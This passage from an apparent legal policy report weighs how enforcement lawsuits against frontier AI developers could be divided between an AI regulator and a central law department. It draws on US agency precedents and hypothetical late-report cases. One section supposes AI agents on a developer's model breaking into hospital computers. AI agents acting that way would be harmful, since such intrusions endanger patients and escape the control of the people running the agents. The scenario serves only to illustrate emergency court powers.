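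Most respondents sided with their former employer on whether Congress should change the system. Former department lawyers feared that the FDA would bring weak cases and create bad precedents for everyone else. The supporters of change, all from the FDA, thought that a single decision-maker would be faster and more predictable. Under the existing system, a company that disliked one office's answer could try the other. Six responses favoured a compromise, such as letting the FDA handle its smaller cases and leaving the largest to the department.

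Daval proposes that Congress give the FDA control of its civil cases, including appeals and the defence of its own rules, and leave criminal prosecutions to the department. Each office would have to tell the other about the cases it brought. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has had a similar arrangement since 1977. Many participants thought that the FDA's litigation office was not ready to lead all its civil cases, so the plan would need money for more lawyers. It would also do little to prevent another salad dressing case, because that was a criminal prosecution, which the department would still control.

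The interviews describe how lawyers on each side experienced the system, but they cannot establish how often the department changed an outcome. The people who replied may have had stronger feelings than the 22 who did not, and the study did not check respondents' estimates against referral records. Predictions of a busier FDA may also be too high, because an agency that had to staff its own lawsuits might ration them much as the department does, a possibility that Daval acknowledges. An AI regulator would do similarly technical work, but it would supervise a few famous companies, so presidents might take far more interest in its cases than they did in the FDA's.

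### The late-report case under central control

Suppose the late-report case arises under a federal law with no exception to section 516. On day 40 the regulator asks for the engineers' messages and the incident logs. The developer hands over the messages but withholds the logs. The regulator cannot go to court on its own to get them, so it asks the department to do so, and on day 120 a judge orders the developer to produce them. The logs show that two engineers discussed the problem on day 0. On day 180 the regulator sends the department a referral that asks for the full $30 million and an injunction to fix the developer's reporting procedures.

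The department's lawyer thinks the evidence is good but worries that an early date of discovery would hurt the government in its other cases. The department agrees to sue, but only if the claim puts discovery on day 20, which cuts the maximum penalty to $10 million. The regulator objects that developers will now delay confirming incidents. It can argue that the choice of date is a policy judgment, on which the department should generally defer to it. The department can reply that the meaning of a word in a statute is a legal question, on which the department has the final say.

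The complaint reaches the court on day 300. The penalty depends only on how late the report was, so the delay does not reduce it. The delay matters more for the injunction, because the developer has kept using the same faulty procedures and could have reported another incident late. The department then settles for $5 million and drops the injunction, and the regulator cannot appeal. The department may want to free its lawyers for a bigger fraud case, or another department may rely on the developer's models.

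If the logs had shown a manager telling staff to hide the incident, the department might have been more aggressive than the regulator. It could have brought criminal charges while the regulator wanted to promise leniency to engineers who came forward, because the regulator relies on them to learn about future incidents. The regulator could have asked prosecutors to hold back but had no power to make them do so.

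If the department settled a case for $5 million, the public would not know that the regulator had asked for $30 million. A legislature that prefers central control could require the department to publish how many referrals it receives from the AI regulator, how long each one waits and the outcome. The department would keep its veto, but legislators could check how often it was used without relying on the memories of retired lawyers.

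## Control by the regulator

A legislature can remove the central law department's veto by letting the regulator sue in its own name. The SEC has worked this way since the 1930s. Its staff investigate, its commissioners vote on whether to sue, and its lawyers argue the case in the trial and appeals courts, all without needing the Justice Department's approval.

At the start of an investigation, SEC staff can only ask people for documents and interviews, and they need a formal order of investigation to issue subpoenas, according to the SEC's *Investor Bulletin*. The SEC's enforcement director used to approve these orders. A revised enforcement manual of February 2026 reserves the decision for the commissioners, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *SEC Revises Enforcement Manual for the First Time Since 2017* (2026). The director also lost the delegated power to go to court over an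 ignored subpoena, according to Foley & Lardner's *The SEC Enforcement Division Announces Significant Changes to Its Processes* (2026).

If the staff think they have a case, they normally send the company a "Wells notice", which sets out the likely charges and remedies. The company has four weeks to reply in writing, and any meeting with a senior official must follow within four weeks of the reply. The staff then write the commissioners a confidential memo that must cover the weak points in the evidence and the company's main arguments. The commissioners vote on whether to file a lawsuit, start an in-house proceeding or do neither.

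The commissioners also vote on settlements. A company that settles may automatically lose certain legal privileges, so it often asks the commissioners to waive that loss at the same time. If they accept the settlement but refuse the waiver, the company typically has five business days to decide whether to go ahead with the settlement, according to Gibson Dunn's *SEC's Division of Enforcement Updates Its Enforcement Manual for First Time*. An AI regulator with the power to approve settlements could have accepted the developer's $12 million in the late-report case without anyone else's approval.

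### What the statute grants and where it stops

The U.S. Code lets the SEC investigate "in its discretion", summon witnesses and ask a judge to enforce a subpoena. The SEC can sue for an injunction, a civil penalty or the return of unlawful profits, but the court sets the amount of any penalty. Before adjustments for inflation, the cap for a company ranges from $50,000 for an ordinary violation to $500,000 for a fraudulent or reckless one that causes or risks substantial losses. If the company gained more than that from the violation, the cap rises to match the gain.

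Two less prominent provisions would be useful to an AI regulator. When a judge grants the SEC an injunction, the SEC does not have to post a bond, a deposit to cover the defendant's losses if the order later proves wrong. If a court ordered a frontier developer to withdraw its main model, those losses could exceed the regulator's budget. A court also cannot combine the SEC's suit for an injunction with other people's lawsuits over the same events without the SEC's consent, so the SEC does not have to wait for them.

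The statute allows the SEC to "bring an action", but some courts have found that similar wording did not let other agencies sue without the Justice Department. However, the same paragraph allows the SEC to send evidence of crimes to the Attorney General, who "may, in his discretion" prosecute. Since Congress named the Attorney General only for the criminal cases, it presumably meant the SEC to conduct the civil ones.

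The SEC therefore cannot prosecute anyone, but civil and criminal cases over the same conduct are common, according to Bradley's *SEC Updates Enforcement Manual, Improving Process and Transparency* (2026). In the past, SEC staff at associate director level or below decided whether to refer a case to prosecutors, usually without asking the commissioners, according to JD Supra's *Key Takeaways from the SEC's Revised Enforcement Manual*. A fairly junior official could bring in prosecutors whose decisions the SEC did not control.

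The SEC also depends on the Justice Department to collect unpaid penalties. If a company ignores a court's order to pay, the SEC may refer the matter to the Attorney General, who "shall" recover the money, although Congress left prosecution to the Attorney General's discretion. Because a court has already ruled against the company by then, the SEC is in a much stronger position than the FCC, whose unpaid penalties the department may choose not to pursue.

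### The argument for autonomy

Supporters of regulator control usually argue first that the people who understand the evidence should judge whether it is good enough for court. In the late-report case, a department lawyer who reads the referral still has to rely on the regulator's engineers to explain the incident logs.

A regulator that controls its own litigation risks the tunnel vision that a former department lawyer described to Daval. The SEC tries to prevent this internally. Two levels of management must approve a Wells notice, the company can respond to it, and the commissioners, who did not run the investigation, make the final decision. The SEC's enforcement director said in February 2026 that a compelling response can affect both the staff's recommendation and the commissioners' vote, according to Venable's *SEC Formalizes Enforcement Process Reforms in Updated Manual* (2026). This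 process provides a real second opinion, but the reviewers share the staff's mission and mostly learn about the case from the staff's memo. They could catch a weak witness, but would be less likely to notice that their reading of "discovered" creates problems for a tax or fraud case elsewhere in government.

Independence does not guarantee expertise. According to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, the law professor Neal Devins and the political scientist David Lewis used two surveys of federal officials in a study. In one survey, the officials' answers suggested that independent agencies had a slightly more skilled workforce, but the difference was not statistically significant. The expertise argument holds for an AI regulator only if the regulator can recruit people who understand frontier models, and most of those people have well-paid jobs at the companies it supervises.

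Autonomy also makes the regulator's threats more credible, but less so if its lawyers are less likely to win than the department's. In the earlier settlement example, the state had an 80 percent chance of winning a $20 million award. The developer therefore expected to lose $16 million if a suit was certain, but only $4 million if the department took up one referral in four. A frontier developer can hire several of the country's best law firms, and a small regulator's lawyers might win only 40 percent of the time. The expected loss would then be $8 million, which is still more than under central control, but two-thirds of the gain from autonomy would be lost. At a 20 percent chance of winning, the expected loss would be $4 million, the same as under central control. If the regulator's chances were any worse, the developer would rather face the regulator than the department.

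The FTC's history supports the claim that one office decides faster than two. Before 1973, the Justice Department handled the FTC's suits for injunctions and civil penalties, while the FTC's lawyers enforced and defended its orders. Karr (2009), in *Independent Litigation Authority and Calls for the Views of the Solicitor General*, reports that the department filed cases late, settled them on terms that did not suit the FTC's policies, and sometimes refused to file them. In 1973 Congress let the FTC represent itself in the lower courts, finding that "inadequate legal authority" had hampered the agency's work. The FTC must still offer some cases to the department first.

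A regulator's own procedures can also delay a suit. Suppose that the AI regulator's lawyers get the incident logs by day 90, 30 days sooner than the department did, and take the same 60 days to prepare the case. On day 150 they send the developer a notice on the SEC's timetable. The developer replies on day 178 and meets with the regulator on day 206. If the vote takes another two weeks, the complaint reaches the court on day 220. That is 80 days earlier than under central control, but the regulator's procedures still take 70 days. The regulator could skip the notice in an emergency, since the notice is optional for the SEC's staff.

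A regulator can sue faster without the department's review, but the case's effects on other agencies may then go unexamined. Central control would not remove this risk. The Solicitor General's office is by far the Supreme Court's most frequent and most successful litigant, but Lemos and Widiss (2025), in *The Solicitor General, Consistency, and Credibility*, point out that it has drawn attention for taking inconsistent positions. Still, a developer would find it less confusing for one office to contradict itself over the years than for two offices to take conflicting positions in the same month.

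Supporters also expect a regulator with a single mission to be harder to divert from it. Karr gives an example from 1961, when the FTC wanted a paper company's copies of reports the company had sent to the Census Bureau. The bureau thought the copies should stay confidential. The Solicitor General, who represented both agencies, told the Supreme Court that the bureau had the better argument, but the Court ruled for the FTC. If the FTC had relied entirely on its lawyer's judgement, it would have given up a case it could win.

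A similar conflict arose in 1968, when the department told an appeals court in *FTC v. Guignon* that the FTC could not enforce its own subpoenas. The court agreed, and the Solicitor General declined to seek Supreme Court review, saying the issue was not important enough. The FTC could do nothing, and the department kept a ruling that enlarged its powers.

But a regulator with a single mission is also easier for companies to influence. An AI regulator would deal every week with the same few frontier developers, depend on them for information and hire some of their engineers. Staff who hoped to work for a developer later might hesitate to sue it. The Justice Department deals with thousands of companies and is harder for one industry to win over. Former officials told Daval that the department sometimes brought food and drug cases that the FDA did not want. If only the regulator can sue, no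 other office can bring a case the regulator does not want, so a regulator that had grown too close to the industry could protect a developer by doing nothing.

A president can also influence an agency that runs its own lawsuits. Karr notes that at most three of the FTC's five commissioners may belong to one party, and that staggered terms usually give the president's party the majority. Any loss of removal protection would increase the president's influence further. Both surveys in Devins and Lewis's study suggested that the White House had less influence over independent agencies than over ordinary departments. Devins (2026) nevertheless argues in *The Executive's Takeover of Independent Agencies* that political bargaining matters more than the design of an agency's statute. The Justice Department thinks that litigation authority makes some difference. In November 2025 Brett Shumate, the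 head of its civil division, said of agencies with their own lawyers, "We don't see their briefs. We don't control their litigation" (Fischer 2025, *Agency Litigation Powers May Be in Trump's Sights, Official Says*).

### Lawyers, witnesses and model evidence

The FTC had roughly 1,100 employees in 2019, according to a list cited in Shah's *Executive (Agency) Administration* (2020). That figure includes economists, investigators and support staff as well as trial lawyers. Suppose an AI regulator had a tenth as many employees, and 12 of those 110 were trial lawyers. If a contested case against a frontier developer needed six of them, two cases at once would occupy the whole team. Developers could work this out from the regulator's court filings, and a third developer might decide it was safe to refuse a settlement.

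Hiring more lawyers would not entirely solve the problem, because a regulator that files one or two cases a year cannot give 12 trial lawyers enough practice. It could have them handle subpoena disputes and in-house hearings between trials, or borrow experienced litigators from the Justice Department. It could also hire a private firm for a big case, but the safety law would have to clearly authorize and fund this, and many firms with the right experience would already work for the developers.

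The regulator would need two kinds of technical experts. Some would help investigators decide which logs to ask for and spot what is missing. Others would testify, and would have to withstand cross-examination by lawyers whose experts may have built the model. An engineer who has just left the defendant might owe it confidentiality or still own its shares, while one from a competitor would have an interest in the result. University researchers would have fewer conflicts but might never have worked with a model as large as the defendant's. The regulator should therefore find and pay outside experts before it has a case.

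Evidence about a model can disappear even if nobody hides it. By the time the late-report case reaches court, the developer may have updated the model several times, and it may no longer behave as it did on day 0. The regulator would have to require the developer to keep the earlier version, its settings and the logs from the first days of an investigation. Messages between engineers matter just as much, because they may show when somebody first recognised the incident. Under the SEC's 2026 manual, staff are to ask companies to preserve communications on every messaging service, including Slack, Signal and those on employees' personal devices. An AI regulator could adopt nearly the same rule.

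Some of this evidence would be dangerous to hold. A log might show how a model broke into a computer network, and a copy of the model would be a target for thieves and foreign intelligence services. The regulator would need isolated computers, a record of everyone who opened a file, and security-cleared experts. Testing the model on the developer's machines under supervision would sometimes be safer, although the developer could then see which tests the regulator ran. Court filings are normally public, so the lawyers would have to persuade a judge to seal the most sensitive exhibits.

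The defendant must also be able to answer the evidence. Under the SEC's manual, staff should make reasonable efforts to show a company the relevant parts of the investigative file before recommending a lawsuit. An AI regulator that did the same would first have to remove details that could identify a whistleblower or reveal another developer's security methods. If a regulator cannot do this reliably, developers will fight every request for evidence, and judges will take their objections seriously.

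### Less control on appeal

The SEC can argue in the appeals courts but needs the Solicitor General to take a case to the Supreme Court. Congress considered changing this in the early 1970s. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote to a House subcommittee in 1971 that the justices unanimously thought it unwise to weaken the Solicitor General's authority over such cases. As Karr points out, the justices had a practical interest in preserving that authority, because they receive far more petitions than they can hear and the Solicitor General's office filters out the government's weaker ones.

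The FTC gained its right to petition the Supreme Court without the Solicitor General in 1975, when Watergate had made Congress suspicious of the Justice Department. In *Unitariness and Independence*, Devins (1994) proposed giving every independent agency this right whenever the Solicitor General will not argue its position. He accepted that the Solicitor General gives the Court a trustworthy account of the government's views. But Congress created these agencies to reach their own decisions, and he argued that only a theory that puts the whole executive branch under the president could justify letting the Solicitor General silence them.

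*FTC v. Schering-Plough* shows how much influence the Solicitor General keeps even under such a rule. A drug company with a patent had settled with rivals that wanted to sell generic copies. The FTC found that the company had paid a rival to stay off the market for longer, which kept prices high. An appeals court held that the evidence did not support this finding and that the payment could have been for a licence to another product. The Solicitor General declined to take the case to the Supreme Court, so the FTC filed its own petition in 2005.

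Although nobody doubted the FTC's right to file, the Court asked the Solicitor General whether it should hear the case. According to Karr, the Court had never before done this when an agency with its own right to petition had asked for review. The Solicitor General replied that the legal question was important, but that the facts made this a poor case for deciding it and that the appeals courts did not yet disagree enough to justify review. The Court refused to hear the case in 2006.

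The Solicitor General's advice may not have changed the outcome, since the Court turns down most petitions anyway. Karr also thinks that waiting can help an agency, because it will have a better chance once the Solicitor General agrees with it. This happened in 2013, when the FTC returned to the Court in *FTC v. Actavis* with the Solicitor General's support and won a ruling that such payments can break competition law. But drug companies had seven more years to make these deals while the law remained unsettled. An AI regulator might find a delay that long much harder to accept, since developers could release and replace several generations of models before the Court decided what "discovered" means.

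An agency's right to petition can still give it some leverage. If the Solicitor General refuses to help, the agency may file a petition with arguments that the Justice Department dislikes. Some FTC officials believed that the Solicitor General supported and took over their petition in *FTC v. Ticor Title Insurance Co.* (1992) so that he could decide how to present it. Karr worries that *Schering-Plough* reduces this incentive, because a Solicitor General who expects the Court to ask for advice can oppose the agency's petition without taking on the case.

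### When the Justice Department opposes an agency in court

Agencies and the Justice Department sometimes take opposite sides in a lawsuit. Shah, a law professor, collected cases in which the department had opposed an independent agency in federal court. In the summer of 2018, Shah worked with a law librarian and three students to run about 350 searches in legal databases, newspapers and earlier scholarship, including extra searches for ten important agencies such as the SEC, the FTC and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They found about 120 cases, and Shah's tables cover 116 of them, from 1943 to 2018.

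| What the department wanted | Cases | Department won |
|---|---|---|
| To overturn an agency decision that bound an executive agency | 58 | 36 (62%) |
| To protect an executive agency's jurisdiction | 32 | 23 (72%) |
| To overturn an agency's approval of a merger or price agreement | 12 | 6 (50%) |
| To advance the president's agenda or power to remove officials | 14 | 7 (50%) |
| All cases | 116 | 72 (62%) |

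Shah concludes that executive agencies use litigation to protect their own powers, often without direction from the president. In a typical case from the largest group, the department challenged a ruling by the Federal Labor Relations Authority that an executive agency had treated its employees unfairly. In some of the jurisdiction cases, the Department of Labor and a commission that reviews workplace safety penalties each claimed the right to interpret the same rules.

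Lawsuits between parts of the government appear to be fairly uncommon. Shah found 116 over 75 years, or about three every two years, although the search missed many unreported cases. Half arose from an agency's power to give orders to other parts of government, which is separate from the power to sue private companies. An AI regulator that supervised only frontier developers would have little reason for such disputes, but it would have more if it could also tell the Defense Department how to report incidents.

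When a dispute did reach court, the independent agency usually lost. The department won 23 of 32 jurisdiction cases. Its success rate is somewhat inflated because Shah counts partial victories as wins, and the department may have fought only the cases it expected to win. Even so, the record suggests that an AI regulator should avoid a public fight with an executive department over the limits of its authority. Shah did not measure the legal fees or delays the disputes caused, or how often two offices gave judges conflicting readings of the law without facing each other in court.

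*Epic Systems Corp. v. Lewis* (2018) shows another drawback of letting a regulator and central government take different positions in court. The National Labor Relations Board and the Justice Department disagreed about whether employers could make workers give up the right to sue as a group. Courts at the time often deferred to an agency's reading of its own statute, but the Supreme Court declined to defer to the board, partly because the government had taken both sides. The Court ended that kind of deference in 2024, so this risk is smaller for an AI regulator. A judge might still give less weight to the regulator's technical judgement if another part of the government disputes it.

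Shah describes the cases brought under President Trump up to mid-2018 as unusually aggressive, because the department filed briefs against agencies in their disputes with private parties when it did not need to take part. The department won only two of the seven cases. But in the late-report case, such a brief could help the developer even if the judge rejected it, because the developer's lawyers could tell reporters that the government itself thought the report was only ten days late, and hold out for a cheaper settlement.

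## Arrangements that share control

Congress has often given both the regulator and the central law department a part in the decision to sue. These arrangements differ mainly in what the regulator can do when the department refuses a case or never answers.

| Arrangement | American example | If the department refuses | If the department stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right of first refusal | Federal Trade Commission, civil penalties | The regulator may sue after 45 days | The regulator may sue after 45 days |
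| Notice and consultation | Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, civil suits | The regulator may sue anyway | The regulator may sue anyway |
| Default representation with a fallback | Environmental Protection Agency, air pollution suits | The regulator's lawyers take over | The regulator's lawyers take over after a "reasonable time" |
| Division by court level | Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, Supreme Court | The regulator cannot go to the Supreme Court | The regulator may go there after 60 days |
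| Division by remedy | Federal Trade Commission, injunctions and crimes | The regulator can still seek an injunction, but nobody prosecutes | The same |
| Division by size of penalty | Environmental Protection Agency, administrative penalties | The regulator can still impose penalties below a cap | The same |

### Forty-five days to take a case

A right of first refusal gives the central law department a set time to take a case, after which the regulator may bring it. For example, 15 U.S.C. § 56 requires the FTC to notify the Attorney General in writing and undertake to consult before suing for a civil penalty. If the Attorney General has not sued within 45 days of receiving the notice, the FTC may sue in its own name, with its own lawyers, and handle any appeal. Read literally, the rule makes the FTC wait all 45 days even if the Attorney General declines the case on the second day. An AI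 statute should let the regulator file as soon as the central law department declines.

*Brief for the United States in Opposition*, a 1995 Justice Department filing by Days, Hunger and colleagues, traces the history of the 45-day rule of 1975. In 1973 a Senate committee proposed letting the FTC represent itself in every civil case under its statute. That November, Congress gave the department only ten days to act before the FTC could seek penalties from companies that had violated its orders. In 1974 a House committee wanted to let the FTC represent itself only with the Attorney General's agreement. The 1975 rule falls between the two committees' proposals.

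The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which polices dangerous household goods, has a weaker right to sue than the FTC. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 2076*, it must ask the Attorney General to represent it, and may sue on its own only if he does not tell it within 45 days that he will. The Justice Department can therefore keep a CPSC case by sending a letter, but must file a complaint to keep an FTC case.

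A slow department could exploit either rule. Suppose it tells the AI regulator in writing on day 44 that it will take the late-report case, then does nothing. Under the CPSC's rule, the regulator has lost its right to sue, with no set date for getting it back. Federal penalty claims generally expire after five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Enforcement of Federal Pollution Control Laws* (2026), so the developer might never be sued. The FTC's rule at least forces the department to open a case, although it could file a minimal complaint and then fail to pursue it.

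A legislature could let the regulator take back a case that the department neglects. Environmental statutes offer a possible test for neglect. They bar private citizens from suing a polluter only while the government is "diligently prosecuting" its own suit. But *Private Enforcement of Federal Pollution Control Laws Part II* (Miller, 1984) found that the test left room for argument about which government cases qualified. A fixed deadline would be easier to apply. For example, the regulator could take over if the department had not sued within 60 days of accepting a case.

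The department can still sue after the 45 days end. In August 1991 the FTC notified the department of a planned suit against five Texas funeral homes, and the department filed it 103 days later, alleging several thousand violations of funeral industry rules. A trial court dismissed the case because it thought only the FTC could sue after day 45. An appeals court disagreed in *United States of America v. Restland Funeral Home, Inc*, reproduced by FindLaw. The statute says that the FTC "may" bring a penalty case after the deadline but gives it "exclusive authority" over some other kinds of case, and the judges took the difference to be deliberate.

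The FTC had authorized the suit against the funeral homes, and its lawyer appeared on the complaint, so the judges did not need to decide what would happen if the department sued over the FTC's objection. They said, though, that the department must not undercut the FTC's rights. An AI statute should answer that question explicitly, because a developer would gain from any dispute over who had the right to sue it.

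### Consultation that the regulator can ignore

Under notice and consultation, the regulator must tell the department about a case and hear its views, but does not need its permission. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which polices lenders, works this way under the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking § 5564*. Its own lawyers conduct its cases, but it must notify the Attorney General when it sues. Congress also gave the two offices 180 days to agree on how to coordinate their work, so that the bureau's civil cases would not interfere with criminal prosecutions.

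If the bureau and the department disagree, the bureau can go ahead. The statute says that the duty to consult does not limit the bureau's authority, including its authority to interpret consumer finance law. Under a similar clause, an AI regulator could argue that the developer discovered the incident on day 0, even if the department preferred to argue for day 20.

In practice, a duty to consult can become a veto. An AI regulator would need the department's goodwill to get a manager prosecuted or a case taken to the Supreme Court. The department might ask it to delay a lawsuit for a few weeks while prosecutors looked at the file, and a cautious regulator would probably agree. After several such requests, its staff might start routinely waiting for the department's approval. The clause that preserves the regulator's authority would not prevent this, because the regulator would have chosen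 to wait.

A time limit on the department's comments would help. The statute could allow ten days, treat silence as no comment, and require any request for delay to be in writing. The regulator could still agree to wait, but there would be a record of who asked for a delay and how long a delay they wanted.

### The Environmental Protection Agency's memorandum

A legislature can also make the department the regulator's usual lawyer and let the regulator's own lawyers take over if the department does not act. The Clean Air Act does this for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). According to the U.S. Code (2013), the agency's head must ask the Attorney General to represent the agency in civil cases under the act. If the Attorney General does not say "within a reasonable time" that he will appear, the agency's own lawyers must do so.

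The two offices set out the details in a memorandum of understanding in June 1977, and Congress wrote it into the act. Miller, who had been the EPA's head of enforcement, describes its deadlines, under which a "reasonable time" can last 150 days. The department has 60 days to file a case that the EPA refers to it, and must then explain any delay. If it takes no action for another 90 days, the EPA may assume that it has declined, and the agency's lawyers may file.

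This agreement is harder to abandon than most because the statute refers to it by date. The Justice Department still applied it in the August 2024 version of its manual, which dates the agreement two days later than the statute does.

The EPA gains less from the memorandum when the department accepts a case, because the department then runs the lawsuit. Under *Litigation involving Environmental Protection Agency* in the Code of Federal Regulations, the department's ordinary rules still determine who may settle or close the claim. An AI regulator with the same arrangement would have a remedy if the department ignored the late-report case, but not if the department took the case and settled it for $5 million.

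### Dividing cases by court, remedy or size

Some statutes divide control by court level. The regulator's lawyers handle trials and appeals, while the Solicitor General controls Supreme Court cases. The CPSC's statute makes no exceptions, but the FTC and the CFPB can sometimes represent themselves in the Supreme Court. Each has ten days after a judgment to ask the Attorney General for permission. If the Attorney General does not act within 60 days, either agency may represent itself. If he refuses, the FTC may still do so, but the CFPB may not.

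Petitions must be filed within 90 days of the judgment. The FTC's 60 days run from the judgment, which leaves it 30 days to file. The CFPB's 60 days run from its request, so if it asks on day 10, it may have only 20 days left. Under either rule, the Federal Election Commission would have known before its deadline whether it needed the Solicitor General's permission.

When authority is divided by remedy, control of a case depends on what the government asks the court to do. The FTC has exclusive authority over its suits for injunctions and for money to compensate consumers, and it enforces its own subpoenas. Penalty cases go through the 45-day procedure. The FTC must send evidence of crimes to the Attorney General, "whose duty it shall be" to bring appropriate proceedings. The CFPB must do the same, but the U.S. Code's *Referrals for criminal proceedings* says only that the Attorney General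 "may" prosecute. The CPSC's own lawyers can conduct a prosecution if the Attorney General agrees, a power few American regulators have.

This division would work badly in the late-report case, because the regulator wants both a penalty and an injunction. It could sue for the injunction immediately while the department sued for the penalty in another court. Both cases would depend on when the developer discovered the incident, and one judge might find that this was day 0 and the other day 20. The same engineers would have to testify twice. The developer would be reluctant to settle with either office, since neither could promise that the other would drop its case.

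The FTC can avoid this because its statute lets it authorize the Attorney General to seek an injunction on its behalf. It did so against the funeral homes, and the Justice Department sought both remedies in one complaint. In a brief defending the shared system, Days and colleagues told the Supreme Court that the funeral homes had not identified any company that had faced conflicting or duplicate suits in the system's 20 years. That is mildly reassuring, although it shows only that the funeral homes had found no such case. A developer facing a very large penalty would have more reason than a funeral home to play the two offices off against each other.

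A legislature can instead divide cases by the amount of money involved. Some pollution statutes let the EPA impose administrative penalties up to a total cap and require a lawsuit for anything larger. The Congressional Research Service reports that the agency opens more than ten administrative cases for each new civil suit, though the caps are only one likely reason. In an American AI law, fines below a cap would still raise the jury question from *Jarkesy*. Settlements can have thresholds too. Under the Superfund law on toxic waste, they need the Attorney General's written approval when the cleanup costs more than $500,000, according to the Justice Department's *United States Memorandum of Law on Representation of Federal Agencies*, filed in a dispute over a polluted arsenal in Colorado.

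A threshold based on the penalty would give an AI regulator a reason to limit its claim. Suppose the department controls every case worth more than $10 million. If the regulator alleges discovery on day 0, the maximum penalty is $30 million and the department takes the case, but accepting a discovery date of day 20 lowers the maximum to $10 million and lets the regulator use its own lawyers. The regulator might therefore concede the legal point it cares about most to keep control of the lawsuit.

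It may be better to divide cases by novelty than by size. The Justice Department's *Directive No. 2024-02* (2024) divides some environmental cases this way between headquarters and the local US attorneys. Local offices handle routine cases under provisions "whose interpretation is well-settled", but headquarters can take back a case that raises new legal issues or has national significance. A legislature could let the AI regulator run routine cases and give the department a say in the rest. In the early years, though, nearly every case against a frontier developer would be new and nationally significant, so the department would have a say in nearly all of them.

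### Three timetables for the late report

Suppose again that the regulator asks for the incident logs on day 40 and the developer refuses. The table shows what happens if the department then does nothing. Under the first two arrangements, the regulator enforces its own subpoenas and follows the SEC's practice of hearing the company before voting on a lawsuit, which takes 70 days.

| Event | Right of first refusal (FTC model) | Notice and consultation (CFPB model) | Default representation with a fallback (EPA model) |
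|---|---|---|---|
| The regulator gets the logs | Day 90 | Day 90 | Day 120 |
| The case is ready | Day 150 | Day 150 | Day 180 |
| The department learns of the planned suit | Day 150 | Day 220 | Day 180 |
| The department's reserved time ends | Day 195 | It has none | Day 330 |
| The regulator files | Day 220 | Day 220 | After day 330 |

In the third column, the department gets the logs for the regulator before it falls silent, on the same timetable as under central control.

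The right of first refusal adds no delay here, because the regulator notifies the department and the developer on the same day. The department's 45 days run out while the regulator is still hearing the developer's side. If the regulator notified the department only after its own vote, the complaint would reach the court on day 265. A statute could encourage early notice by letting the regulator notify the department before finally deciding to sue.

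The CPSC's rule would be slower because its 45-day period also applies to subpoenas. If the department did not respond, the logs would not arrive until day 135, and every later step would also come 45 days later.

Under the EPA model, the fallback to the regulator's own lawyers comes too late to matter in many cases. In the late-report case, the department filed on day 300 when it had sole control. Under the memorandum, it could still wait until day 300 and file before the regulator's lawyers could take over. The 60-day deadline would have some effect, since the department would have to explain on day 240 why it had not yet sued.

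An active department would change the first column most. If the department filed on day 194, it could allege discovery on day 20 and settle for $5 million, and the regulator could not bring the penalty case itself. Days and colleagues mention that an appeals court, applying an older version of the statute, said in passing that the department could not seek a larger penalty than the FTC had requested. That limit would not help a regulator that thought the department had asked for too little.

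### A model that should be offline tonight

Suppose the regulator learns at 6 p.m. that AI agents running on a developer's newest model are breaking into hospital computers. The developer believes a software update will stop them and refuses to take the model out of use. The regulator's engineers think the update will fail and want a judge to suspend the model tonight.

If a 45-day right of first refusal covered every lawsuit, the regulator could not go to court that evening unless the department took the case. The department might well agree within an hour, but the regulator would have to wait if the department's duty lawyer wanted to read the evidence first, or if another department that used the same model asked for time. The wait could last up to 45 days, during which agents that broke into 20 hospitals a day would reach 900.

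The same 45-day wait does little harm in the late-report case, because it does not reduce the penalty and the government has years to sue. The department can use the time to check whether the regulator's reading of "discovered" will cause trouble elsewhere. In the hospital case, any benefit from that check comes after most of the damage is done.

A shorter deadline for every case would not solve the problem. With only a day to respond, the department could not properly assess a $30 million penalty claim, and its right of first refusal would mean little. A day would also be too long for the hospitals. The FTC's provision for urgent deadlines would not help either. It gives the department only half the time a court allows if the court's time limit could end the FTC's right to act before the usual wait is over, but no court rule sets a time limit for stopping a dangerous model.

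Congress has kept some urgent cases outside the 45-day procedure. The FTC can seek an injunction immediately, though it has to inform the Attorney General, who may join the case. The CPSC normally has to wait for the Justice Department, but the U.S. Code lets it use its own lawyers in cases about imminent hazards "notwithstanding any other provision of law". An AI regulator with a similar exception could notify the department and file the same evening, and perhaps have an order by midnight. The department could join the case the next morning.

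An order that the regulator issues itself might be even faster. Several pollution statutes let the EPA order a company to correct a violation without first proving it to a neutral decision-maker, and under the Clean Air Act the agency can act on "any information available". But if the company ignores the order, the Congressional Research Service notes, the agency's main recourse is to sue. In air pollution cases, the EPA must first ask the Attorney General to represent it and wait a reasonable time for an answer. An AI regulator would need the right to enforce its emergency orders in court the same night.

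A regulator might call ordinary cases emergencies to avoid going through the department. The judge would provide some check, because the regulator would have to show a present danger to get the order. A legislature could also apply the exception only to the suspension. The regulator could then seek to take the model offline without the department, but would have to go through the 45-day procedure before seeking a penalty for the hospital break-ins.

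### Reasons, reports and consent to settle

Some safeguards would work with any of these arrangements. The simplest is a duty to explain a refusal. The Attorney General must give the FTC written reasons for declining to take its case to the Supreme Court, but the statute does not require reasons for declining a penalty case. According to regulations reprinted by CustomsMobile, the department's civil lawyers already have to record their basis for settling or closing a claim in a memorandum kept in the file. Writing a short version for the regulator would take little extra work, and the regulator would then know whether to gather more evidence or give up.

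Reports to the legislature can expose a pattern of refusals if they state how many there were. The CPSC must report every year on its enforcement actions, settlements and court cases, and on the number of civil penalties and the money they raised. The statute does not require it to report how many times it asked the department for a lawyer and was turned down. An AI law could require that figure, but because the regulator would supervise only a few frontier developers, reporting even one refusal might reveal a secret investigation. The regulator could give the details to a legislative committee in confidence and publish them once the investigation had closed.

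The regulator's lawyers can also work on cases the department runs. The Clean Air Act requires the department to include EPA lawyers to the extent the memorandum allows. In the late-report case, a regulator's lawyer on the trial team could explain the incident logs and would hear about settlement talks early. But the lawyer could not block a bad settlement without a separate right of consent.

When the Attorney General represents the FTC in the Supreme Court, he needs the FTC's consent to settle or drop the case, or to concede that the FTC was wrong. A similar rule would probably have stopped the Justice Department from changing sides in the Harris Funeral Homes case. The FTC's statute has no such rule for penalty cases in the lower courts, where most cases settle.

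An AI law could extend the right of consent to trials, but it would have to say what happens when the regulator refuses consent. Otherwise the department might have to keep arguing a case it wanted to end, and would probably argue it badly. The better rule would give the regulator, say, 14 days to take over the case, after which it would have to accept the settlement. A regulator that objected would then have to use its own lawyers and budget to continue the case.

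### How often the department takes a case

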